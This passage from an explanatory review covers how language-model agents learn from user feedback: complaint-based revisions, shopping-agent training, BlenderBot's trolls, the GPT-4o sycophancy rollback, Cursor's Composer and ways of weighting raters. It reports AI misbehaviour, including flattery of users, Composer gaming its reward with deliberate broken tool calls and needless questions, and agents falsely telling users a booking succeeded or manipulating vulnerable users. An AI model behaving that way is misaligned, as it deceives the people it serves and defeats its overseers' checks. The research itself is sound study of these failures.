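| Judge picked the repaired answer when only the complaint led to a repair | 34% | 54% |

The last row covers 215 cases for the large model and 274 for the small one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that a model has trouble recognizing that an error has been fixed if it could not have found the error itself. They tested this on 2,000 answers with planted errors, such as a database command that deletes all users instead of only the inactive ones. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it picked the repaired answer 87.7% of the time if it could fix the error unaided, but 72.2% if it had needed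 feedback. The stronger judge almost always preferred an original answer to a copy that differed only in the planted error, but it did much worse when the two answers also differed in style and layout.

The case for a blind spot in AI judges is fairly good, but the figures from real conversations support it only weakly. The resolution rate measures whether a revision did what the complaint asked, so showing a model the complaint should raise the rate even if the user was wrong. People also agreed only weakly with the automatic check on 63 real cases, with a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors. A low kappa alone doesn't show how often the check was wrong. But the same check decided which answers counted as repaired, so the judge may sometimes have been right to prefer the other answer.

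The planted errors have known corrections, but the model that planted each error also wrote the feedback about it, and real users give less reliable feedback. Accurate feedback helped even when it was vague. Just saying "wrong" raised the resolution rate by about 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one.

Missing context in the evaluation also explains only part of what Liu and colleagues found. They had a reward model compare new answers written with and without the user's complaint. On the LMSYS data, the answer written with the complaint won 19% of comparisons when the reward model was given only the original request, and 48% when it was given the complaint as well. The choice of evaluation matters a great deal, but the answer written with the complaint had no advantage even when the reward model was given the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit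 to carry over to training, but they only revised answers and did not train a model.

### Training on conversations and purchases

Jin and colleagues did train one, Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. In the first, the model rewrote answers in response to users' complaints and learned from the pairs with DPO. In the second, which also works for users who never complain, it wrote 64 answers to each request, and a reward model picked the best and worst using a short profile of the user's preferences. Each method had a control that left out what was specific to the user:

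| Training | Predicted user preference | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without the user's complaint | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites with the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |
| Reward without a user profile | 47.9% | 77.0% | 64.4 |
| Reward with a user profile | 51.3% | 77.9% | 64.3 |

For the first measure, OpenAI's o3 model predicted whether a user would prefer the trained model's answer to ChatGPT's original one. The other two are standard tests of general requests. Most of the improvement came without any user-specific information. Rewrites with complaints raised the first score by 19.5 points, while rewrites without them raised it by 13.8. On the standard tests, complaints and profiles made almost no difference. The remaining 5.7-point advantage on the first measure may be somewhat inflated, because o3 relied on user profiles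 made with the same prompt as those used in training.

Filtering mattered more than the complaints did. Training on complaints raised the first measure by 23.4 points when a reward model removed poor rewrites and other low-quality pairs, but by only 2.5 points without that filtering. Ten people who compared answers preferred the trained models to the untrained one 73–74% of the time, but they did not compare the trained models with the controls. Jin and colleagues also replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's to avoid training on ChatGPT's text, so a user's complaint might concern a fault that the new answer didn't have.

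In a separate experiment, feedback on mathematical solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The users were simulated, and they pointed to the first wrong step using labels that human annotators had supplied. This is good evidence that accurate feedback helps even when it only locates the error, but few real users could locate errors so reliably.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations with their token-by-token method. Most gains were small. For example, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 83.9% to 85.0% on an instruction-following test and from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on hard mathematics and coding prompts.

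The test closest to the shopping example is from the Chinese retailer JD.com. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used logs from the retailer's shopping agent to train Qwen3-8B with a method called LOFA. The first stage used about 6,300 sessions that had ended in a purchase. The agent received a reward of 1 for ranking the purchased product first, 0.63 for ranking it second, less for lower places, and nothing for ranking it outside the top ten. The second stage used about 7,400 customer reactions and a token-by-token method much like Kleine Buening and colleagues'. About two thirds of the reactions added a requirement that the agent could have inferred, and only 8% explicitly criticized the agent for ignoring a requirement the customer had stated.

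| Training | Purchased product ranked first | Average ranking reward | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 0.444 | 55% |
| Purchases only | 41% | 0.639 | 57% |
| Reactions only | 28% | 0.442 | 60% |
| Purchases, then reactions | 42% | 0.651 | 60% |

Training on purchases improved the agent's product ranking, while training on reactions mainly improved how it handled customers' concerns. The ranking improvement is large and doesn't depend on an AI judge. But the tests used old logs, so no customer dealt with the newly trained agent. The tests also counted any product the original customer didn't buy as a worse choice, even if that customer had never noticed it.

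The second result is less secure because the same AI model that interpreted the reactions also judged whether the new answers resolved the issues. In one published example, a customer wanted only outfits that could arrive that day. The original agent listed sets that would arrive the next day, and the customer left without replying or buying anything. The trained agent recommended sets from two of the same brands and said they were available for 30-minute delivery, and the judge credited it with resolving the issue. The example includes no delivery data to support this promise. If the promise was false, the judge gave the agent credit for telling the customer what they wanted to hear.

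LOFA counted this customer's silence as a complete rejection, but silence is hard to interpret. Jin and colleagues think praise is so rare because satisfied users often just leave. A purchase is a clearer signal because it costs money, but the customer makes it before trying on the boots.

### Helpful users and trolls

In August 2022, Meta put a chatbot on a website open to adults in the United States to learn from their feedback. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) argued that paid crowd work does not scale and may not reflect what ordinary users care about. Users could click thumbs up or thumbs down and give a reason for a thumbs down. About 31% of users clicked one or the other at least once, but they reacted to fewer than 5% of the chatbot's messages.

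Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, had three crowd workers judge a sample of the same messages:

| User's reaction | Share that most crowd workers called good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 89.7% |
| None | 82.5% |
| Thumbs down: other reason | 70.5% |
| Thumbs down: nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Thumbs down: inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Thumbs down: off topic | 38.4% |

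A thumbs down was much more informative than a thumbs up, though crowd workers still approved of nearly half the messages that users had disliked. The users may have been right about those messages, since they knew better than the workers what they had wanted.

A reward model trained on about 94,000 user reactions predicted crowd workers' judgements with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 88.8% for one trained on about 23,000 crowd labels. A model trained on both sources, after suspicious users were removed, reached 89.2%. The test favoured the crowd labels because crowd workers had also labelled the test data. The final chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, gave good responses 94.4% of the time, up from 85.3%, but it had learned from paid labels and safety data as well as from users.

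In roughly 30% of cases, users were abusive or tried to provoke the chatbot. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, studied how to learn from the helpful users without learning from these "trolls". They simulated small groups in which half the users were trolls and trained a classifier to recognize unsafe text from everyone's labels. The best filter first trained classifiers on parts of the data and compared their predictions with the labels they had not seen. It then removed users whose labels often disagreed with the predictions, along with individual suspicious labels from everyone else. These are the final classifier's error rates:

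| Behaviour of the trolls | No filter | Best filter | All wrong labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse 80% of labels | 31% | 12% | 8% |
| Label carelessly | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Call everything safe | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Send only disguised unsafe text and call it safe | 21% | 28% | 5% |

Looking at a user's whole record helped because trolls tend to repeat their behaviour. The filter made results worse in the last row, where the classifier rates the trolls' texts as harmless and their labels therefore seem trustworthy. Similarly, in real conversations, Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praise a model for complying with a harmful request. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would reinforce that compliance.

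The assumption that half of all users are trolls is extreme, however, and much of the feedback in BlenderBot 3's hostile conversations seemed genuine. Crowd workers approved of 81% of the messages that hostile users had liked, compared with 92% of those that other users had liked.

### The GPT-4o rollback

Removing trolls doesn't help when sincere users approve of answers that are bad for them. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

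OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the clicks probably increased the sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

For example, suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.6 points above a flattering one, while users' clicks favour the flattering answer by 0.4. If both signals have full weight, the candid answer still scores 0.2 higher overall. If another change halves the weight of the main signal, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher. OpenAI has not published the actual weights. It called its explanation an early assessment and mentioned other possible causes, including the model's memory of past conversations, so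 it is uncertain how much the clicks contributed.

It is better established that the checks before release failed. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new model, and released the update because the results looked good. The test measured clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. Since clicks were also part of the training reward, a model that had learned to please users would tend to do well on both the reward and the test.

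This problem differs from the one in experiments where models learn to mislead paid evaluators, because a user can fully understand a flattering answer and still like it. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That signal takes longer to arrive, since someone who quits a job with a chatbot's encouragement may click thumbs up that evening and regret the decision months later.

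## What happens when an agent learns from users over many rounds

When an agent learns from users over many rounds, each model produces the behaviour that people react to, and their reactions train the next model. An error in one round therefore changes what people see in the next. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update within days. If it had instead trained the next version on that week's clicks, the new model would have learned from people's reactions to flattery.

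Some of these errors die out and others grow. Suppose the shopping agent buys the right boots in a share p of its attempts. Customers approve of a share a of these successes and a share b of the failures, and each night the agent learns to reproduce the mix of attempts that customers approved. Its odds of success the next day are

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If customers approve of 60% of successes and 20% of failures, the agent's odds of success triple every night, so a success rate of 20% rises to 43% after one night and 69% after two. Careless customers only slow the agent's learning, as long as they approve of successes more often than failures.

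But b doesn't stay fixed, because training makes only the approved failures more common. Suppose 20% of the first day's attempts find the right boots, 10% end with the wrong boots and a convincing claim that they are waterproof, and 70% fail obviously. Customers approve of 60% of the successes, 90% of the convincing failures and none of the obvious ones:

| Nights of training | Right boots | Convincing failures | Obvious failures | Attempts that customers approve |
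|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 70% | 21% |
| 1 | 57% | 43% | 0% | 73% |
| 2 | 47% | 53% | 0% | 76% |
| 3 | 37% | 63% | 0% | 79% |
| 5 | 21% | 79% | 0% | 84% |

The agent improves on the first night because the obvious failures disappear. After that, it gets worse every night, while customers approve of more and more of its work. If customers had approved of successes and convincing failures equally often, the success rate would have settled at 67%.

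New feedback can also correct old errors. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied this on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback. When researchers retrained the reward model on new feedback each round, policies tended to exploit its faults less, although the gains shrank over time. Restarting each round from the original model was reliable, while policies started in other ways often failed to recover from early mistakes. The benchmark's feedback came from the same preferences that defined success, so a new round could reveal where the last policy had exploited the reward model, whereas the boot customers make the same misjudgment in every round.

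Three projects repeatedly trained agents on feedback from different kinds of users. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the replies of people who played a picture game with it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on programmers' reactions. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small agents every night on the reactions of simulated customers.

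| Setting | Who reacts | Can they see the outcome? | What training keeps | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture game | Paid players | Yes | Moves that drew a satisfied reply | Success rose from 31% to 82% |
| Composer | Programmers at work | Partly | Rewards computed from their reactions | Small gains, and two tricks for avoiding bad rewards |
| Simulated shop | Simulated shoppers | Yes | Attempts that a judge accepted | Anything from lasting gains to collapse, depending on the judge |
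| Simulated customer service | Simulated customers | No | Attempts that a judge accepted | 80% of lessons were failures |

### A game in which the player knows the answer

In Chen and colleagues' game, a person and a model both see ten abstract shapes. Only the person knows which three to five are the targets. The person describes them, the model selects shapes, and the person sees each selection immediately. A reply such as "no that is a bird, try again" is therefore reliable evidence about the model's last move.

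After each round of about 330 games, the original version of the same 8-billion-parameter model read the conversations and labelled each move as positive or negative. It didn't know the targets or who had won. The most successful variant then trained from scratch on all the positive moves collected so far. These are its success rates:

| Round | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
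| Games won | 31% | 55% | 67% | 79% | 77% | 77% | 82% |

In the last round, the researchers also had people play with the starting model again. It won 33% of its games, so almost none of the gain came from players becoming more experienced.

People who read the conversations afterwards judged that more than 90% of the moves labelled positive had drawn a positive or neutral reply, so few failures entered the training data. Reading a player's reaction was also easier than working out the right move. Three people judging the same turns agreed 93% of the time on whether the player was satisfied, but only 65% of the time on exactly what the model should have selected. Players earned a bonus for winning, which gave them a reason to correct mistakes instead of politely accepting them.

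One variant deteriorated despite this good feedback. It used KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs, and continued each round from the previous round's model. Its success rate reached 52% in the second round but fell to 47% in the third, and it began to produce meaningless commands such as "Deselect select". Another KTO variant, which set neutral replies aside, improved in every round and reached 66%. So continuing from an earlier model doesn't always cause a breakdown, but an unstable training method can make a model worse even when the feedback is reliable.

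The experiment is strong evidence that a model can learn from real people's replies over several rounds without anyone labelling the training data. But it involved 33 experienced workers playing a single game, and Chen and colleagues expect that their models lost some other abilities. Unlike these players, customers of a shopping agent rarely have a complete answer in mind before they start, and they rarely see at once whether each step was right.

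### Programmers' reactions to a coding agent

Cursor's loop is much faster, at about five hours per cycle. Software turns programmers' interactions with the current version of Composer into rewards, and training uses them to adjust the model's weights. The company tests the new version for regressions and then releases it. Because the cycle is so short, nearly all the training data come from the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

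In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The company reported these figures itself and did not publish the underlying rates, the number of users or the number of training rounds. The measures are also probably close to the rewards used in training. OpenAI's flattering model did well in an earlier A/B test for much the same reason.

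Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the agent made a broken tool call. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1, attempting a task with a 30% chance of success scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while making a broken call scores 0 because the example is discarded. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor stopped this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

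Composer then learned a less obvious way to exploit its reward, by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on its edits, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. A good agent should ask when a request is unclear, but the reward gave Composer no reason to stop asking. Cursor noticed through monitoring that edits were becoming rarer and changed the reward.

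Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with real users than in simulations, because people with work to finish will object, and each trick then serves as a bug report. However, users' objections protect against a trick only if they affect the reward. Users may well have objected to the broken tool calls, but Cursor's software discarded the evidence.

User reactions may play a smaller part in training later versions of Composer. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes training on inserted hints and automatically generated tasks but does not mention users' reactions. Models can exploit generated tasks too. In one, the model had to rebuild a deleted function and recovered part of it from a leftover cache file.

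Tencent's code-completion tool learns from finished code instead of from what programmers say about its suggestions. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how, after a programmer has moved on, the tool treats the code left in place as the correct answer, whether the programmer accepted the model's suggestion, edited it or replaced it. Another language model trims this code and filters out poor examples. The completion model can therefore learn even when its suggestion was bad, because the programmer has supplied the correct code.

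Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's own programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of all code that came from the model also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, which suggests that the tool didn't raise acceptance just by making only easy suggestions. These too are company figures, and the team kept improving its data processing during those months, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from repeated learning. Programmers also leave quick workarounds in their code, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge, and the model would learn these as correct answers.

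### Nightly lessons in a simulated shop

Kongsilp's study is the most detailed test of how errors accumulate. It covers 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year. In each run, an agent attempted 30 tasks a day, a simulated user reacted to every attempt, and a judge decided which attempts to keep as lessons. Each night, the agent trained on the new lessons along with lessons from recent days. The training changed only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model.

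Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the agent has 15 steps to find and buy a product that matches a request. The agent was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Its score is the average quality of its results on 50 tasks that it never trained on, from 0 to 100. Kongsilp compared five judges, with five runs for most conditions:

| Judge | Basis for the decision | Average score on day 14 |
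|---|---|---|
| True outcome | WebShop's own score for the purchase | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The type of reaction that the simulated shopper gave, read without error | 42 |
| The agent alone | Its own steps and purchase | 27 |
| The agent, with the user's reply | Its own steps and purchase, and what the shopper said | 23 |
| A separate reader | The request, and what the shopper did and said next | 23 to 45, depending on the version |
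| No training | | 14 |

Agents that judged their own work improved at first and then declined, much like the agent in the boots example. They averaged 55 on day 7 and 27 on day 14 when they didn't see the shopper's reply, and 45 and 23 when they did. In separate year-long runs, agents that saw the reply peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended the year at 5, while an agent trained on true outcomes finished at 61. Four adapter designs all failed to prevent the decline.

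The separate reader was a second small model that never changed during a run, so the agent's training couldn't corrupt it. Its first version worked fairly well with simulated shoppers who reacted plainly. Kongsilp then made the shoppers more realistic by letting them complain politely, settle for a poor product, or thank the agent and give up. When the agent failed to buy a pair of loafers, one shopper left saying "thank you so much for trying to help me!" The second version of the reader gave this reaction the top score, so the failed attempt became a training example.

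Three of the five runs with this reader fell to scores between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. Each of those three had learned from one, two or three of these polite goodbyes. The other two runs reached 55 and 57.

The first night was especially dangerous because the untrained agent usually bought nothing. If it failed to buy in 24 of its 30 tasks and half of those shoppers gave up, that would be about 12 shoppers on the first day. In a later test, the second reader mistook 15.8% of such goodbyes and polite complaints for success. At that rate, the 12 shoppers would produce about two false lessons. Runs with a reader had at most six lessons on the first night, so two false ones could be a large part of the training. Failed attempts were also often longer than successful ones, and each step counted as a separate lesson. When Kongsilp counted each attempt only once and postponed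 training until there were five new lessons, two of the five runs still collapsed.

The third version of the reader first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and only then whether the verdict was good. It misread only 1.0% of the goodbyes and polite complaints as success, but it also recognized fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. The test was somewhat easy for this version because Kongsilp had designed it after seeing the earlier collapse and had put a goodbye almost identical to one in the test in its labelling guide.

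With this stricter reader, four of five runs scored 53–60 on day 14, close to the 63 for true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single goodbye. The other four then fell to 36–44 by day 30 and 9–22 by day 60, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures.

Kongsilp could not explain the fading. These agents got only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for agents trained on true outcomes. Some earlier runs with even fewer lessons kept their gains, but those runs lasted only 14 days. The gains may have faded because the agent repeated the same lessons. It kept roughly its last 40 to 50 lessons for nightly practice, so at two a day it would train on each lesson for about three weeks, instead of about two days. Kongsilp suggests limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day to test whether scarcity is the cause.

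Across 97 of the 14-day runs, agents with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). The correlation was −0.61 without the runs judged by true outcomes. Kongsilp points out that both figures are partly circular, because an agent that has collapsed can produce only failures. The first night is a fairer test because all agents started at about the same level. In seven of the 20 runs with a reader, the agent learned from a failure that night, and six of those runs ended with scores between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, one agent never learned anything and stayed at 6, and the rest ended at 28 or higher.

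The collapses were sudden partly because the agent had learned such a simple skill. Before training, it bought something in 19% of the test tasks. After 14 days of training on true outcomes, it did so in 99%, but the average quality of a purchase had fallen from 67 to 63. It had mostly learned to finish the purchase, and a few polite goodbyes from shoppers were enough to teach it to stop doing so. A larger model that already completes its purchases would have less to learn from good feedback, and a little bad feedback might do it less harm. Kongsilp chose how often the simulated shoppers said polite goodbyes rather than measuring it in real customers.

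### Outcomes the customer cannot see

A more careful reader can't recover information that the user never had. Kongsilp tested this on τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service in which an agent changes bookings and orders. A program checks the resulting database to decide whether the agent succeeded, but the simulated customer sees only the conversation. Agents trained on airline and retail tasks for 30 days, and were tested on those and on telecom tasks, which they never practised.

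The stricter reader interpreted the customers correctly, and they were sincerely grateful. Yet 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. In one, a customer thanked the agent warmly for cancelling flights, although the agent had not completed the task. These are the average shares of test tasks that the larger agent, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed before and after training, over three runs for each judge:

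| Tasks | True outcome: day 0 / day 30 | Reader: day 0 / day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 28% / 35% | 25% / 2% |
| Retail | 11% / 6% | 11% / 3% |
| Telecom | 32% / 10% | 33% / 8% |

The airline result is the clearest evidence that learning from customers' thanks can harm an agent. Before training, the reader had accepted 6% of successful airline conversations and 30% of failed ones. At these rates, the formula for the boots predicts that one full round of learning would cut a success rate of 25% to about 6%. Some airline tasks require the agent to refuse a request, which may make customers less likely to thank it. The acceptance rates are rough because the reader had accepted only 34 conversations across all the tasks.

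The declines in retail and telecom have other possible explanations. Agents that learned only from true successes declined there too. About three quarters of their lessons came from airline tasks, so they may have lost other skills as they specialized. The smaller agent barely changed on the tasks it practised, and there was no untrained comparison group. The tests were small, so differences of less than about 10 points could be noise.

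Agents can also learn to exploit what users can't see. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the agent's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the agent mentioned the error. Within a few rounds, the agent learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip by raising doubts about the weather. This is the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues' theory predicts.

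In another task, the agent advised users with personal problems. Even when only 2% of users gave high ratings when it encouraged harmful behaviour, the agent learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and treated everyone else normally. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Williams and colleagues built the tasks to reward manipulation, and language models supplied all the ratings. The study therefore shows that repeated training can produce such behaviour, but not how often it would.

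Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured with real people how much a rating changes once the outcome is known. They trained one shopping chatbot on feedback that a language model gave straight after the advice. They trained another on feedback that the language model gave after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the television the customer bought had the required resolution. Then 200 people each shopped with one of the chatbots. They rated it from 1 to 5 when they had decided whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement:

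| Feedback used in training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. Only buyers learned anything new before the second rating, so their ratings of the first chatbot probably fell by more than the average.

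Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes can help even when they are inaccurate. The simulation ignores the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating. Their shopping test used the simplest kind of outcome, a feature that the product either has or lacks. A leak that appears in a pair of boots after three months is harder to simulate. By the time the customer complains, a company that retrains its agent as often as Cursor does could have trained more than 400 new versions.

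## Choosing, weighting and helping teachers at scale

A company that retrains its agent every few hours has to pay for a steady supply of judgments. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites a price of $0.67 for one human preference label and calculates a price of $0.0011 for one from the language model GPT-4o, so the human label costs about 600 times as much. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts its own human labels at $0.10 to $0.70 each. Its team of fewer than 20 trained annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair of answers and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. Comparing two long agent runs would take longer and cost more.

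Suppose the developer of the shopping agent can afford 300 judgments. It could collect one judgment on each of 300 comparisons, collect several on each of fewer comparisons, or hire better teachers and get fewer judgments.

### More judgments, more items or better teachers

If three raters are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

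$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 \approx 0.78$$

With five raters, the same calculation gives 84%. If all the raters make the same mistakes, a panel of any size stays at 70%. Most real cases lie in between. For example, a confident closing message might mislead every rater on 20% of comparisons, while each rater is right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall, but three raters now reach only 77%, five reach 79%, and no panel can exceed 80%.

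Even when errors are independent, a panel is not the best use of the money if the developer has plenty of comparisons to label. When labels are right with probability *a*, the signal in *n* of them is worth about *n*(2*a* − 1)² error-free labels, by the same arithmetic that gave the cost of random flips:

| Use of 300 judgments | Accuracy of each label | Worth in error-free labels |
|---|---|---|
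| 300 comparisons, one rater each | 70% | 48 |
| 100 comparisons, majority of three | 78% | 32 |
| 60 comparisons, majority of five | 84% | 27 |

Part of the loss comes from the majority vote, which records 2–1 and 3–0 as the same label. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found a similar pattern in three collections of emotion labels. The first extra vote on an item improved predictions of the panel's votes about three times as much as the second did. In all 15 budget settings, spreading a fixed budget over many items worked better than concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14. The researchers warn that this is not a universal rule.

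By the same formula, a judgment from a teacher who is right 85% of the time is worth three from teachers who are right 70% of the time. A developer could therefore pay the better teacher up to three times as much. This holds only if the cheaper teachers' errors are random.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

To pay or weight teachers by accuracy, the developer has to know who is accurate. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that standard monitoring methods don't fit preference data, because there is no correct answer to check each label against and the annotators differ from one another. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method estimates the right answers and the teachers' accuracy together.

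Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each judge the same 100 pairs of shopping runs. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each teacher's accuracy is the same for every pair and that either run in a pair is equally likely to be the better one.

1. Take the majority's choice as a first guess at the right answer. Anna agrees with it on 85 pairs, Ben on 81 and Carla on 73, so their first estimated accuracies are 85%, 81% and 73%.
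2. Use these accuracies to work out how likely the majority is to be right on each pair. When Anna disagrees with the other two, the odds in favour of Ben and Carla are (0.81/0.19) × (0.73/0.27) ÷ (0.85/0.15), or about 2 to 1.
3. Re-estimate each teacher's accuracy, with every possible answer counted in proportion to its probability. Anna now gets part of the credit for the pairs on which she was outvoted. The estimates become 82%, 77% and 66%.
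4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

| Votes | Pairs | Chance that the majority is right, first round | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 39 | 98% | 97% |
| Anna against Ben and Carla | 15 | 67% | 28% |
| Ben against Anna and Carla | 19 | 78% | 85% |
| Carla against Anna and Ben | 27 | 90% | 93% |

The final accuracies are 90% for Anna, 70% for Ben and 60% for Carla, and Anna's vote now outweighs the other two combined. By these estimates, a simple majority would be right on 83% of the pairs, which is worse than asking Anna alone.

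The information comes from how often each two teachers agree. Anna and Ben agree on 66 pairs, Anna and Carla on 58, and Ben and Carla on 54. If errors are independent, doubling an agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of the two teachers' values of 2*a* − 1. For Anna, this means

$$2a - 1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.32 \times 0.16}{0.08}} = 0.8$$

and so *a* is 0.9.

The method fails when teachers share an error. Suppose Carla is as accurate as Ben, at 70%, but both reward confident closing messages. They agree with each other on 90 pairs, while each agrees with Anna on only 66. The same calculation then estimates Ben's and Carla's accuracy at about 95% and Anna's at 68%, so the developer would give the least weight to the best teacher. Testing the teachers on a few pairs with known answers would reveal the mistake.

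The full method gives each teacher a table of error rates instead of a single accuracy. Each cell is the probability that the teacher gives a particular label to an item of a particular true class (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2016). The table can represent a teacher who rarely misses a bad run but often rejects good ones.

### Training on the estimates

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the Dawid–Skene method to preference data with three possible labels (the first answer, the second or a tie). Its system, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), drops pairs whose most probable true label is a tie and trains on the rest, giving more weight to those on which reliable raters agree. With equally reliable raters, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 split gets 0.51, so the weighting is fairly mild.

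Tests of the system used two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and three training methods, including DPO. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for long answers, rose in all 12 combinations of dataset, model and method. It rose by 1 to 3 points with DPO. The largest gains, of up to 12 points, came with SimPO, which had been unstable on the original labels. On Arena-Hard, scores rose in ten combinations and fell slightly in two.

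The researchers also removed parts of the system for the Llama model trained on MultiPref:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Estimated labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both | 38.3% | 46.6% |
| DPO without the raters' least confident labels | 36.1% | 45.2% |

Most of the gain came from the estimated labels, but it is less clear that knowledge of individual raters produced it. The estimation raised the share of ties from 12% to 29% in MultiPref and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2, so much of the benefit may come from discarding doubtful pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the record in place of a rater's identity, and RGPO still helped. A useful control would drop the same number of pairs with split votes, without estimating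 anyone's reliability.

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) weights raters with a faster calculation. It measures how the raters' votes vary together across all the pairs, finds the main pattern of shared variation (the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix), and gives larger weights to raters who follow that pattern more closely. In 300 simulated crowds of 7 to 15 raters, most with error rates between 15% and 40%, the weighted vote made fewer errors than the majority vote about 90% of the time. The difference in error rate was usually between 0 and 4 percentage points, and it grew when raters differed more in accuracy.

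For a crowd whose weighted vote was about 4 points more accurate, agents trained on the weighted votes did better on three simulated robot tasks. For a crowd where the two votes were about equally accurate, the agents differed little. These results leave out the best two and worst two of every ten runs. The method also requires every rater to judge every pair, so the budget can't be spread over as many items.

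### Who should judge which comparison

Some comparisons don't need a person to label them. In the hybrid preferences project, Miranda and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 label the MultiPref dataset. They trained reward models on various mixtures of human and GPT-4 labels and recorded each model's score on RewardBench, a test of reward models. They then fitted a regression to predict the score from the kinds of items that went to people, such as those with long prompts or very similar answers. This let them compare thousands of possible mixtures without training a reward model on each one.

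On MultiPref, a mixture with about 37% human labels beat the all-human dataset. At the prices above, labelling 10,000 pairs would cost about $2,490 instead of $6,700. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests. Miranda suggests that simple items may not need human labels, while very complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for models. However, the system chose mixtures by their predicted RewardBench scores, and a test with fixed answers is a poor guide to what customers prefer when tastes differ.

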